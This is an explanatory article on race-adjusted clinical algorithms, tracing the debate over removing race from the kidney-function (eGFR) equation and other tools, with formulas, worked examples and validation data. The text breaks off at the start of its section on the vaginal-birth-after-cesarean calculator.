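# Removing Race from Clinical Algorithms: Kidney Function, Birth After Cesarean, and Whether Race-Blind Models Hide Inequity

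## What are race-adjusted clinical algorithms, and what is the dispute about?

A clinical algorithm is a set of rules that uses facts about a patient to produce something a doctor can act on, such as a diagnosis, a risk or a dose. Some are flowcharts or printed tables. Many are equations that run in a laboratory's software or on a website, where a clinician enters details such as age, blood pressure and a test result and gets a number. *The Extent Of Gender/Sex Variables Included In Clinical Algorithms Across Medical Specialties* (Davis, Danielsen and Hsiao, 2026) counted 602 tools on one such site, MDCalc. More than 65% of US physicians use MDCalc every month, according to *Online database of clinical algorithms with race and ethnicity* (Visweswaran, Sadhu and colleagues, 2025).

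A race-adjusted algorithm uses the patient's recorded race as an input, so two patients of the same age and sex with identical blood tests can get different results because one is recorded as Black. Doctors often call this "race correction". A race-blind model, often called "race-free" or "race-neutral", leaves race out. Since 2020, medical societies have rewritten several of the best-known formulas without race, and doctors and researchers still disagree about whether that was right and whether it was enough.

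### Three kinds of formula

Arguments about race in medicine often run together formulas that do quite different jobs.

An estimating equation calculates a quantity that exists in the body now but is hard to measure. The standard example is kidney function, where the usual equation estimates how fast the kidneys filter blood from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), in millilitres per minute per 1.73 square metres of body surface. A laboratory can measure filtration directly by injecting a marker and timing how fast the body clears it, so researchers can check the estimate against a value close to the true rate.

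A prediction model gives the chance of a future event, such as a vaginal birth after an earlier cesarean or a healthy person developing diabetes. Similar models give the chance that a patient already has an undiagnosed disease, such as a urinary infection in a feverish toddler. Researchers cannot check a single prediction, because the patient either has the event or does not, so they check many at once by waiting and counting how many patients have the event.

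A reference equation gives the value that counts as normal. In spirometry, a common lung test, a patient blows into a machine that records the volume of air. Because taller people have bigger lungs, the software compares that volume with the one typical of healthy people of the same age, sex, height and, until recently, race. By convention, the lower limit of normal is the 5th percentile of that healthy population, so 5% of healthy people fall below it (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026, *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*). If the reference value is 4.0 litres and a patient exhales 3.0, the result is 75% of normal. If the reference value for a Black patient is 3.5 litres, the same breath is 86% of normal. No direct measurement can settle which reference value is right, because the answer depends on whom one picks as the healthy comparison and whether one regards a lower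 group average as harmless variation or as the result of bad air and poor medical care.

For this reason, a finding about one kind of formula does not carry over to the others. An experiment can show how many millilitres a kidney equation is off by, but no experiment can test a definition of normal in quite the same way.

### How race enters a formula

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) describes how race usually enters a clinical algorithm. Researchers collect data on patients and their outcomes and run a regression, a statistical procedure that weights each characteristic by how strongly it is associated with the outcome when the others are held fixed. They keep the characteristics that correlate with the outcome. Because health outcomes in the United States differ by race, race is often one of them.

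The weight given to race can be a multiplier, a coefficient inside an exponent, or a number of points. The 2009 version of the kidney equation multiplied the eGFR of a patient listed as Black by 1.159. The Kidney Donor Risk Index, which estimates the risk that a transplanted kidney will fail, gave Black donors a coefficient of 0.179. Since e to the power 0.179 is about 1.2, this raised the estimated risk for a Black donor's kidney by about 20%. High blood pressure in the donor had a smaller coefficient, 0.126. A heart failure score from the American Heart Association adds three points for any "nonblack" patient, which raises the predicted risk of death.

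The race entered into these calculators is less precise than the calculations that use it. In the kidney calculation, race was a check box, the subject of The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025). Sometimes patients have reported their own race on a form, and sometimes a clerk or clinician has decided it for them. Visweswaran and colleagues found 49 distinct race and ethnicity categories in the calculators they catalogued, and most online versions don't indicate who belongs under "other". Vyas and colleagues ask whether a pregnant woman from the Dominican Republic who identifies as both Black and Hispanic should get two deductions in the birth calculator, and what a doctor should enter for a patient with a white mother and a Black father, questions the guidelines did not answer.

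Most participants in the dispute accept that race is a social category. People sort one another by appearance and ancestry under rules that change, and US authorities added "Middle Eastern or North African" as a racial category only in 2024. Genetic variation is greater within racial groups than between them. The sickle cell mutation, which many clinicians associate with Black patients, protects against malaria and is common in parts of Africa, the Middle East, the Mediterranean, Southeast Asia and Latin America. A social category can still correlate strongly with health if it affects where people live, what work they do, whether they have insurance and how doctors treat them. A regression picks up the correlation whatever its source, so researchers cannot tell from the weight alone whether the cause is a gene, a polluted neighbourhood or a missed referral.

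### Calibration and decision thresholds

If a hypothetical score gives each of 200 patients a 10% risk of a heart attack in the next ten years, and about 20 of them have one, the score is calibrated, meaning that predicted and actual rates agree. If 14 of those heart attacks occur among the 100 patients in group A and 6 among the 100 in group B, the score is still calibrated overall, but it is too low for A and too high for B. Adding group membership as an input would correct this by predicting 14% for A and 6% for B.

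Suppose also that doctors prescribe a preventive drug when a patient's risk score is 8% or higher. This is the decision threshold, the score at which care changes. Under the score without group membership, all 200 patients get the drug. Under the better calibrated score, only group A does. Six people in B who are heading for a heart attack no longer get the drug, and 94 who are not avoid taking it needlessly. Whether this is an improvement depends on the drug's benefits and harms. It also depends on why B's rate is lower. If members of B see doctors less often and some of their heart attacks are never recorded, the true number is higher than six.

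Most patients are far from a decision threshold. Visweswaran and colleagues point out that a new formula changes everyone's result but probably changes decisions for only a small subset. Near a threshold, the effect can be large. US patients can join the kidney transplant list once their eGFR falls to 20. A Black patient whose eGFR would have been 18 without the race multiplier had a reported eGFR of 20.9 with it, which was too high to join the list.

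### How the dispute began

In 2003 the *New England Journal of Medicine* ran a debate on race in medicine and cautiously favored continuing to record patients' race. Two years later the US Food and Drug Administration approved a heart failure drug, BiDil, specifically for Black patients. The current movement to remove race from clinical algorithms dates from about 2019. Adibi and Sadatsafavi write that medical students led it at first and that it grew stronger after a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020.

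The article by Vyas and colleagues appeared in the same journal about three weeks after the murder. It listed 13 race-adjusted tools, for uses ranging from heart surgery to kidney stones. Vyas and colleagues granted that the developers had followed "a defensible empirical logic", but objected to turning a correlation into a formula. They wrote that an adjustment might be justified if racial differences in the data came from genes, but that this was exceedingly unlikely. More often, they argued, the differences reflected the effects of racism, in which case an adjustment would not address the cause and might direct care away from the people racism had harmed. They proposed that physicians ask whether a race correction has robust evidence and sound statistics behind it, whether there is a plausible causal mechanism for the racial difference, and whether using the correction would relieve health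 inequities or make them worse.

The evidence for some of the race adjustments was weak. The STONE score for kidney stones gave "nonblack" patients 3 extra points out of a possible 13, but an outside validation study found that race did not predict stones. The article offered less evidence that the adjustments harmed patients. For most of the 13 tools, it said that the adjustment "may" or "could" divert care. The adjustments also moved risk estimates in different directions. The heart failure score put Black patients at lower risk, which might mean they get less attention, while the surgical calculator raised a low-risk Black patient's estimated risk of death in bypass surgery from 0.492% to 0.586%, which might keep them from getting the operation. The article supported the continued use of race in research to describe disparities and stated, "We do not believe that physicians should ignore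 race."

In September 2020 members of Congress told the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to review the use of race in clinical algorithms. According to the Council of Medical Specialty Societies' *Reconsidering Race in Clinical Algorithms*, the reviewers found only 12 studies, out of some 8,500 articles, that addressed the effect of algorithms on racial disparities. Four showed that an algorithm could improve equity, one found no effect, and seven found that algorithms could perpetuate inequity, some by including race and some by excluding it.

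### How far removal had gone by late 2026

Specialty societies began dropping race without waiting for the federal review. The American Academy of Pediatrics decided in 2020 to remove it from all its guidelines, according to *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues, 2023). The kidney and birth formulas dropped race in 2021, and the American Thoracic Society switched to race-neutral lung testing in 2023. The race-free PREVENT equations, which estimate cardiovascular risk, became standard in March 2026, according to an internist writing in Undark (*Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments*, 2026).

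Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that two societies refused to remove race from calculators for thoracic surgery and osteoporotic fractures because accuracy would have fallen disproportionately, which the societies judged unfair to underserved groups.

| Formula | Kind | Effect of recorded race in the older version | Status by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function (eGFR) | Estimating equation | Result × 1.159 if Black | Race-blind |
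| Birth after cesarean | Prediction model | Lower chance of success if Black or Hispanic | Race-blind |
| Urinary infection in small children | Prediction model | Risk about 2.5 times higher if not Black | Race-blind |
| Kidney Donor Risk Index | Prediction model | Risk of failure about 20% higher if donor Black | Race-blind |
| Lung function | Reference equation | Normal value 10–15% lower if Black, 4–6% lower if Asian | One averaged standard |
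| Surgical risk | Prediction model | Risk of death up to 20% higher if Black | Race retained |
| Fracture risk, US women | Prediction model | Risk × 0.43 if Black, 0.50 if Asian, 0.53 if Hispanic | Race retained |

Visweswaran and colleagues found 48 clinical tools that used race or ethnicity: 42 risk calculators, five laboratory tests with different normal ranges, and one treatment recommendation. Developers had revised only seven of them by early 2025. Those seven included some of the most consequential tools, so the count understates the change for patients. The count also leaves out medical software built on artificial intelligence, because almost none of the makers publish whether race is an input.

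Hospitals have dropped race-adjusted algorithms at different speeds. Twelve health systems around Philadelphia agreed to abandon four of them together, according to *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*, a notice from AONL, an association of nurse leaders. The California Health Care Foundation (CHCF) attributes the survival of the older tools to the difficulty of coordinating clinicians, software vendors, specialty societies and insurers, who each control a part. In November 2026, KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* reported that a growing number of specialties and institutions had moved away from race-based tools. The same month, Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, offered hospital leaders criteria for when to retain race as a variable, at a time when the federal government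 was narrowing its requirements.

### Three positions

Some critics want race removed from clinical formulas. The NYC Health Department's *New York City Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms Inaugural Report* (2022), published with eleven partner institutions, presents their case at length. It argues that racism, not race, causes most of the differences between groups, so a formula that corrects for race attributes the harm to the patient's biology and treats it as normal. It also argues that racial categories are too vague to apply to individuals, especially the one in seven American babies who are multiracial. Finally, the coalition argues that race correction teaches doctors false beliefs. It cites a 2016 study in which a significant proportion of medical trainees held such beliefs, including that Black people have less sensitive nerve endings.

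A second camp favours race-aware models, which take race as an input where it makes estimates more accurate for each group and so improves decisions. Its members need not think race is biological. They treat it as a proxy for causes that nobody has measured yet, and argue that a model without it may fit the majority and be inaccurate for everyone else. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023) describes the concern that omitting race could reduce accuracy for all groups and hurt minority patients most. At the 2023 meeting behind the Council of Medical Specialty Societies' report, the kidney specialist Neil Powe asked, "What is the replacement? Could the replacement do more harm than good?" *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) reports that a panel of 14 experts later advised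 against removing race before anyone has examined the effect in the particular clinical setting.

The third position is that removing race is not enough, and can mislead, unless someone measures and acts on the causes of unequal health. Its holders call these causes structural inequity, meaning differences that arise from how institutions, housing, income, insurance and medical treatment are arranged. Horsfall and colleagues warn that a race-blind model can still encode race through variables such as insurance status, and so reproduce a disparity while appearing neutral. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues want algorithms to account for the social determinants of health, which are living conditions such as income, housing and access to care. Like the statisticians, they call their approach "race-aware", but they use the term more broadly, and they accept race as an input when the purpose is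 to counter a known inequity. They want clinics to record patients' social circumstances in a standard form at routine visits, so that doctors have this information when they use the formula.

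## How did race enter the kidney function equation, and what replaced it?

Researchers can check the kidney equation against directly measured filtration, so it is a good test of how removing race affects accuracy. Its race term also had stronger statistical support than most race terms in other clinical algorithms.

### What creatinine can and cannot show

Muscles release creatinine into the blood at a fairly steady rate, and the kidneys clear it. When a person's blood level is stable, the kidneys must be removing creatinine about as fast as the muscles make it:

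filtration rate × creatinine in the blood ≈ rate of creatinine production

If filtration falls by half and creatinine production stays the same, the creatinine level in the blood roughly doubles. A doctor who knew a patient's production rate could therefore work out filtration from one cheap blood test, but doctors do not routinely measure production, and it varies a good deal from person to person. Melanie Hoenig, a kidney specialist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, described two extremes in the pathology magazine CAP Today (Titus, 2021). A patient whose muscles have wasted because of cirrhosis makes little creatinine, so the kidneys look healthier than they are, while a bodybuilder makes a lot, so healthy kidneys look impaired. Diet and physical activity also matter, so NephJC, an online journal club for kidney specialists, counts occupation and socioeconomic status among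 the influences on creatinine.

An estimating equation replaces the patient's unknown creatinine production rate with an average for people who resemble the patient. Women and older people have less muscle on average, so at a given creatinine level the equations give them a lower eGFR. Race entered the equations as another characteristic, like age and sex, for estimating creatinine production.

### The multiplier, from 1999 to 2009

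One of the earliest equations, from 1976, had no race term, because all 249 people in its data were White men. The interim report of a later task force, *Reassessing the Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases* (Delgado, Baweja and colleagues, 2021), traces what followed. A national survey showed that Black adults had higher creatinine on average than White adults. Researchers who measured filtration directly then found that the difference remained between Black and White people with the same measured GFR. In 1999 investigators from the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) Study considered 16 possible predictors of measured GFR, and race proved to be a substantial one. Most laboratories came to use a short version of their equation, which since a recalibration in 2006 has read as follows (the sign ^ means "to the power of"):

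eGFR = 175 × creatinine^−1.154 × age^−0.203 × 0.742 if female × 1.212 if Black

The race term raised a Black patient's result by 21%. Many researchers saw this as progress at the time, since Black Americans have a high risk of kidney failure and the 1976 equation had not accounted for them.

The MDRD equation was less reliable in people with healthy kidneys. In 2009 a research group, the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI), pooled 8,254 people from ten studies to make a replacement. According to *Estimated glomerular filtration rate in observational and interventional studies*, the aim was to match the MDRD equation below an eGFR of 60 and improve on it above that. The new equation was:

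eGFR = 141 × min(creatinine/κ, 1)^α × max(creatinine/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 if female × 1.159 if Black

κ is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women, roughly the creatinine level of a healthy person in mg/dL. "Min" means the smaller of the two numbers in the brackets and "max" the larger, so only one of these terms affects the result at a time. Below κ, the equation uses the exponent α (−0.411 for men, −0.329 for women). Above κ, it uses −1.209, so the estimate falls more steeply as creatinine rises.

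For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6 mg/dL, dividing by κ gives 3.6/0.9 = 4. Since 4 is larger than 1, the "min" term equals 1. The "max" term is 4^−1.209, or about 0.187, and the age term is 0.993^50, or about 0.704. The result is 141 × 0.187 × 0.704 = 18.6. If his record lists him as Black, the last term raises it to 21.5, above the transplant list's threshold of 20.

### The muscle-mass explanation

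Doctors usually justified the multiplier by saying that Black people have more muscle on average and so make more creatinine. Under pressure to drop race, one San Francisco hospital kept printing two results for each patient but relabelled them "high muscle mass" and "low muscle mass". Neil Powe, the hospital's chief of medicine, told Titus that the change "stereotyped ethnic groups even more".

The evidence for the muscle explanation is poor. Adding height and body weight to the equations did not improve the estimates in adults, although body weight is a crude guide to muscle because it includes fat. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* reviews a more direct test by Hsu and colleagues, who allowed for several influences on creatinine other than filtration and found that leaving race out still produced a systematic error. If muscle fully explained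 the difference, these adjustments should have removed most of it.

Other explanations are also unproven. In US adults, the proportion of African ancestry correlates with creatinine level, but when the task force reviewed the evidence, nobody had compared genetic ancestry with measured GFR. The task force concluded that researchers do not understand why the difference exists.

Part of the multiplier's 16% increase may also reflect whom each study recruited. In the 2009 data, 37% of non-Black participants had diabetes, compared with 11% of Black participants. Healthy prospective kidney donors made up 17% of the non-Black group and under 3% of the Black group. The regression adjusted for age and sex but not for these differences.

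### Keep it, drop it or replace it

Beth Israel Deaconess dropped the multiplier in March 2017 and was, by most accounts, the first US institution to do so. The University of Washington's health system and Mass General Brigham in Boston followed in June 2020, according to *Dropping race-based eGFR adjustment gains traction in U.S.* (MDedge). Laboratories kept the 2009 equation but calculated every patient's result as they had for non-Black patients. Thomas Sequist, who led the change at Mass General Brigham, objected that doctors were applying an equation derived from a few thousand people to millions, and that dividing patients into Black and non-Black ignored the genetic diversity among Black patients. He and others also argued that the multiplier delayed Black patients' transplant referrals by raising their eGFR. Mallika Mendu, a kidney specialist in the same system, had found that nearly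 a third of its Black patients would move to a more severe stage of kidney disease without the multiplier. She told MDedge that she would rather overdiagnose patients than fail to diagnose them in time.

Andrew Levey, who had led the development of both the MDRD and the 2009 equations, argued for caution about removing race. In *Kidney Disease, Race, and GFR Estimation*, Levey, Titan and colleagues (2020) acknowledged that using race had limitations and that researchers only partly understood why Black participants in the 2009 data had a measured GFR 16% higher, on average, than others of the same age, sex and creatinine. But because of this difference, deleting the race term would make Black patients' estimates systematically too low. Underestimates can do harm, since doctors reduce or withhold some drugs when eGFR is low. The paper proposed that doctors tell patients when race affects a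 result, make allowance for those who decline to state their race, and share decisions with them. It also recommended careful use of cystatin C, another substance in the blood that indicates filtration, as a check on creatinine.

In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology announced a joint task force to settle the matter. Its members had already taken public positions on both sides. Powe, one of the two chairs, and Lesley Inker, a kidney specialist at Tufts Medical Center, had co-authored the cautious proposal. Mendu had stopped using the multiplier in her own practice, and Nwamaka Eneanya had written a widely noticed commentary questioning it. Members declared their leanings at the first meeting and agreed to keep their deliberations confidential, so the public record of the dispute consists mainly of their earlier positions and the reports they later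 signed together.

The interim report presents the cases for and against removing race. Some experts argued that removal would bring Black patients earlier diagnosis, specialist referral and access to transplants. Others argued that race, though poorly understood, captured something real about creatinine, and that assigning Black patients the non-Black value could create new disparities. Delgado and colleagues wrote that nobody had shown conclusively that the multiplier had caused existing disparities. They noted that Black patients were already being referred late to kidney specialists before laboratories began reporting eGFR widely.

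### Refitting the equation

Inker and the CKD-EPI group supplied an alternative to both keeping and deleting the multiplier. They went back to the 8,254 people in the 2009 data, 31.5% of them Black, and ran the regression again without telling it anyone's race. Every coefficient changed:

eGFR = 142 × min(creatinine/κ, 1)^α × max(creatinine/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 if female

κ is unchanged, and α is now −0.302 for men and −0.241 for women. For the 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6, the calculation is 142 × 0.189 × 0.733 = 19.7, whatever his race.

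Laboratories that only deleted the multiplier would have reported 18.6 for him. The refitted equation gives 19.7 because it fits a single curve to everyone in the data. At any given creatinine level, the Black participants had higher measured GFR on average, so the curve runs between the two groups. For this man, it is about 6% above the old non-Black value and 8% below the old Black value.

Non-Black patients' results therefore changed too. A 50-year-old white man with a creatinine of 3.4 has an eGFR of 19.9 under the 2009 equation, which is low enough for the transplant list, but 21.1 under the 2021 equation, which is too high to qualify on that test.

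### Where the error went

The group then tested old and new equations on 4,050 people from 12 studies, none of whom had contributed to the original data. It compared each person's eGFR with their measured GFR. The table gives the median error in ml per minute per 1.73 square metres.

| Equation | Black participants | Non-Black participants | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 creatinine, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
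| 2009 creatinine, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021 creatinine, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
| 2012 cystatin C, no race term | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low | 0.8 |
| 2012 creatinine and cystatin C, with race | 2.5 too high | 0.6 too high | 1.9 |
| 2021 creatinine and cystatin C, refitted without race | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 |

Critics were right that the multiplier overstated Black patients' kidney function. But in these data, removing it lowered Black participants' estimates by about 10.8, when a reduction of about 3.2 would have made their error equal to everyone else's. Removing the multiplier therefore left a larger gap in error between the two groups than keeping it did.

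The refitted creatinine equation halved the underestimate of kidney function for Black participants compared with simply deleting race, but it overestimated kidney function for everyone else by 3.9. The gap in error between the groups stayed at 7.6, more than twice the gap with race in the equation and in the opposite direction.

No choice of training data could have closed this gap. When the researchers varied the weight of Black participants in the data from 0 to 100%, the error in each group changed but the gap between them did not. An equation that uses only creatinine, age and sex must give the same estimate for Black and white patients who match on all three, even though their measured GFR differs on average. The developers can only choose where that estimate falls between the two groups. Black people were 31.5% of the data but about 13% of the US population, so an equation fitted in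 proportion to the population would have stayed closer to the non-Black value and underestimated Black patients' GFR by more.

The gap between the groups is more certain than which group has the larger absolute error. The studies did not all measure filtration in the same way. When the researchers corrected for this, the 2009 equation's estimates were accurate on average for Black participants and too low for the others, but the gap was unchanged.

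The new equation looks better on some other measures of accuracy. Kidney specialists often report the share of estimates that fall within 30% of measured GFR. This share was 85.1% for Black participants and 89.5% for the others with the 2009 equation, and 87.2% and 86.5% with the 2021 equation. The gap nearly closed because accuracy rose a little for Black participants and fell for the others. This standard is loose, though. If someone's true GFR is 60, any estimate from 42 to 78 counts as accurate, a range that covers three stages of kidney disease. The share of people whom the equation put in the correct stage fell slightly in both groups, from 63.2% to 61.8% for Black participants and from 68.5% to 66.7% for the others. Hoenig told Titus that none of these numbers were very good.

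The error in one person's estimate is often several times larger than the gap between the groups. The gap still matters because it shifts the estimates for everyone in a group in the same direction, which moves many people across a diagnostic threshold. The researchers applied the equations to a national health survey and projected that the 2021 version would raise the estimated number of Black adults with chronic kidney disease from 4.6 million to 5.2 million and lower the number for other adults from 25.2 million to 22.0 million.

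The evidence is most limited near an eGFR of 20, the transplant eligibility threshold that has drawn the most attention. The test data included only 579 Black people, and only 14 of them had a measured GFR below 30. The study provides fairly good evidence of how the equations perform in Black people with normal or moderately reduced kidney function, but little evidence for those near the threshold.

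### The task force's choice

The task force heard from 97 experts and some 450 students, clinicians, patients and others. It considered 26 ways of estimating GFR, according to *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (Charles, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), an overview by National Kidney Foundation staff. Of the 12 approaches without a race variable that Titus describes, seven had an obvious weakness, because they came from data that included no Black people. The equation also had to use a substance that every laboratory could already measure.

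The final report, *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation* (Delgado, Baweja and colleagues, 2022), appeared online in September 2021, on the same day as the study behind the new equation. It recommended that all US laboratories immediately switch to the refitted creatinine equation. It also called for wider use of cystatin C and for research on new markers of filtration and ways to end disparities in care. One reason the task force gave for its choice was that the new equation had "potential consequences that do not disproportionately affect any one group of individuals".

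How well the refitted equation does depends on the measure. Its largest average error for either group is 3.9, against 7.1 with the multiplier deleted, and its errors are nearly the same size in both groups but in opposite directions. The gap between groups is therefore no smaller than with deletion, and it is larger than with the race-adjusted equation. In its interim report, the task force had said that equations should not produce more bias for one race than for another. The refitted equation comes close to that standard on the 30% measure but falls short on average error. The task force accepted this partly because a single equation would end the confusion caused by hospitals making their own changes, and partly because it saw creatinine as only a first test. "One value does not make a diagnosis," Cynthia Delgado, the other chair, told Titus. "Which is why we rolled out two recommendations."

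### Why cystatin C

Cystatin C is a small protein that cells throughout the body make and the kidneys filter out. Its level depends much less on muscle than creatinine's does. The 2012 cystatin C equation has never had a race term, and in the 2021 test its error differed between Black and non-Black participants by only 0.8, which could easily be chance. If the racial difference in creatinine came from how kidneys filter, or from how laboratories measured filtration, it should have appeared with cystatin C as well. Its absence suggests that the cause is in how people's bodies produce or handle creatinine.

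Cystatin C alone is no more accurate than creatinine for an individual patient, because it has its own sources of error, which researchers understand even less well. Since the two markers have different sources of error, an equation that uses both is more accurate than one that uses either alone. With the combined equation refitted without race, 90.5% of estimates for Black participants and 90.8% for the others fell within 30% of measured GFR. The gap in average error between the groups was 3.0, almost the same as for the old creatinine equation with race (3.2). Adding a second blood test therefore recovered nearly all the accuracy between groups that was lost by leaving out race, though estimates for non-Black patients still tended to run high.

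Cost and logistics limit the use of cystatin C. In 2020 Medicare paid $5.12 for a creatinine test and $18.52 for cystatin C. US laboratories run more than 250 million creatinine tests a year, so adding cystatin C to every one would cost about $4.6 billion at those rates. The task force recommended it mainly to confirm results in adults who have kidney disease or are at risk of it. In 2021 only about 2% of US laboratories ran the test in-house, and most of the rest had to send samples away. By 2023, 65.8% of the laboratories in a College of American Pathologists survey had adopted the new creatinine equation, but only 7.3% had adopted the one that combines creatinine and cystatin C, according to Charles and colleagues. Most patients therefore got the creatinine equation, which shifted error between groups, instead of the combined equation, which reduced it. The task force had only simulations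 of how the new equations would affect diagnoses, waiting lists and transplants.

### The European equation

Many European researchers prefer an equation from the European Kidney Function Consortium (EKFC). It starts by dividing a patient's creatinine by Q, the level typical of healthy people in the patient's population. For a patient over 40 whose creatinine is at or above Q, the formula is:

eGFR = 107.3 × (creatinine/Q)^−1.132 × 0.990^(age − 40)

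Below Q the exponent is −0.322, and for patients aged 40 or younger the age term drops out. The formula has no race term, but race can enter through Q. *Performance of the 2021 Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate CKD-EPI Refit* (Ilori, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested the equation at a county hospital in Dallas with Q set at 1.0 for Black men, 0.93 for white men and 0.73 for all women. With these values, the 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6 has an eGFR of 22.8 if he is Black and 21.0 if he is white. This race adjustment of almost 9% is about half the size of the old multiplier. Outside the United States, *Clinical factors associated with biased estimation of glomerular filtration rate* (2026) also used a Q that varied with sex and ethnic group.

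Laboratories can instead use one Q for everyone of the same sex. Ilori and colleagues cite an evaluation in more than 12,000 US adults in which both the race-free and the population-specific versions had a smaller median error than the 2021 American equation, with a similar share of estimates within 30% of measured GFR. Among 171 patients with a measured GFR at their own hospital, however, the American equation had the smaller median error in both Black and white patients, and the difference in the share within 30% was too small to distinguish from chance. Some of those patients were kidney donor candidates, so they may not represent the hospital's patients in general.

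The EKFC's cystatin C equation, which leaves out both race and sex, avoids the difficulty over Q. Pottel, Björk and colleagues reported in *Cystatin C–Based Equation to Estimate GFR* that it was more accurate than commonly used equations in cohorts from Europe, the United States and Africa.

### Tests in other populations

The 2021 equation tends to overestimate GFR in non-Black people, as recent studies outside the original data often find. *Measuring or estimating glomerular filtration rate in potential kidney donors* found that it overestimated measured GFR by 11.5 on average, the most of any creatinine equation compared. Such an error could make donating a kidney look safer than it is. In 2025, *Impact of Muscle Mass on the Performance of Creatinine‐Based eGFR Equations* found that 78.8% of the 2021 equation's estimates in transplant recipients fell within 30% of the measured value, compared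 with 82.4% for the 2009 equation and 84.3% for the EKFC equation.

The split between Black and non-Black also hid differences among non-Black patients. Before 2021, US studies of measured GFR had too few Asian, Hispanic and Native American participants to show whether creatinine relates to GFR differently in these groups. The refit raised GFR estimates for all of them because the 2009 equation had treated them as non-Black. *Evaluation of Race-Neutral Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in an Indian Population* reports from preliminary data that the 2009 equation already overestimated GFR significantly in India. If so, the refit made the overestimate larger.

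The largest recent test, the British AIM CKD UK study, compared five creatinine equations with measured GFR in 15,879 adults at 11 centres. Researchers presented the results at the UK Kidney Week conference in 2026. All five equations overestimated kidney function, according to *New study questions accuracy of kidney function tests used across NHS*. The 2021 American equation was accurate for 70.1% of participants overall and 58% of South Asian participants. EMJ's *UKKW 2026* (2026) notes that overestimates on this scale could delay diagnosis and treatment, particularly in some ethnic groups. A later analysis of the same cohort found two newer equations more accurate across ethnic groups, especially for South Asians, but GMJ News' *New kidney function equations show promise across ethnic groups* (2026) adds that doctors still need studies of patient outcomes before adopting them widely.

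Equations that combined cystatin C with creatinine were also more accurate than creatinine alone in England, according to *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation* (2026), a study of people with moderate kidney disease. Its firm conclusions apply to white patients, and it could not establish which equation is most accurate for Black and South Asian people living in England. Evidence is even more limited in Africa. *Measurement of kidney function in Malawi, South Africa, and Uganda* found that few studies had ever checked the creatinine equations in the region, and its researchers built a new equation from filtration measurements they took in the three countries.

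## How did race enter the calculator for birth after a cesarean, and what replaced it?

A kidney equation estimates kidney function, which exists whether or not a doctor measures it. The calculator for birth after a cesarean predicts an outcome that doctors help determine, because a clinician decides when labour has gone on too long and the patient needs surgery. Researchers can count how often the predictions come true, but they have no equivalent of measured GFR to show whether each woman could have given birth vaginally.

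### Labour or another operation

A pregnant woman who has had one cesarean can schedule another or try to give birth vaginally, an attempt doctors call a trial of labour. If it succeeds, she has a vaginal birth after cesarean (VBAC). If it fails, she has an unplanned cesarean. About 517,000 US women a year have a repeat cesarean and about 80,000 have a VBAC, according to Rubashkin (2022), in *Why Equitable Access to Vaginal Birth Requires Abolition of Race-Based Medicine*.

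The main danger of labour after a cesarean is that the old scar on the uterus tears open. This happens in about 0.5% of labours after one cesarean, and about one tear in 12 kills the baby or injures its brain, or roughly one labour in 2,400. A planned cesarean largely avoids that risk, but it is major surgery, with more bleeding and infection and a slower recovery than a vaginal birth. Each further cesarean also raises the risk that in a later pregnancy the placenta will block the cervix or grow into the wall of the uterus, and that surgeons will have to remove the uterus (Foley, Blee and colleagues, 2025, *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Trial of Labor After Cesarean Attempts*).

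A successful trial of labour generally causes fewer complications than a planned cesarean, and a failed one causes more. A woman's chance of success therefore affects which choice is safer for her. Her choice may also depend on how much she wants to avoid surgery, how many more children she hopes to have and how she remembers the first birth. Ethicists whom Rubashkin cites consider both options reasonable and want doctors to favour neither.

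US practice has swung between vaginal birth after cesarean (VBAC) and repeat cesarean. In 1996 the VBAC rate was 28%. After studies drew attention to the danger of a torn scar, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists advised that hospitals offering VBAC should have a surgical team "immediately available". Many hospitals could not comply, and by 2004 the rate had fallen to 9.2%. In 2010 the National Institutes of Health made raising the rate a public health priority. A reliable prediction was supposed to help by identifying women who had a good chance of success but would otherwise have had another cesarean.

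### The 2007 calculator

William Grobman and colleagues in the Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units (MFMU) Network, a federally funded group of research hospitals, developed the tool that most US obstetricians came to use. *Development of a nomogram for prediction of vaginal birth after cesarean delivery*, published in 2007, presented it as a nomogram, a chart from which a doctor can read off a result. The data covered 7,660 women at 19 academic hospitals who had had one earlier cesarean with the usual low, horizontal cut and then a trial of labour at full term with a single, head-down baby. The group considered only facts that a doctor could learn at the first prenatal visit, and chose six: age, body mass index (BMI), ethnicity, any earlier vaginal birth, any earlier vaginal birth after cesarean (VBAC), and whether the reason for the first cesarean was likely to recur. A labour that stopped progressing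 may recur, while a baby lying feet first usually does not.

The calculator first adds up a score, w. The NYC Health Department printed the formula in its report on race-adjusted tools:

w = 3.766 − 0.039 × age − 0.060 × BMI − 0.671 if African American − 0.680 if Hispanic + 0.888 if any earlier vaginal birth + 1.003 if a vaginal birth since the cesarean − 0.632 if the reason may recur

It then converts w into a probability between 0 and 1:

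chance of VBAC = e^w / (1 + e^w)

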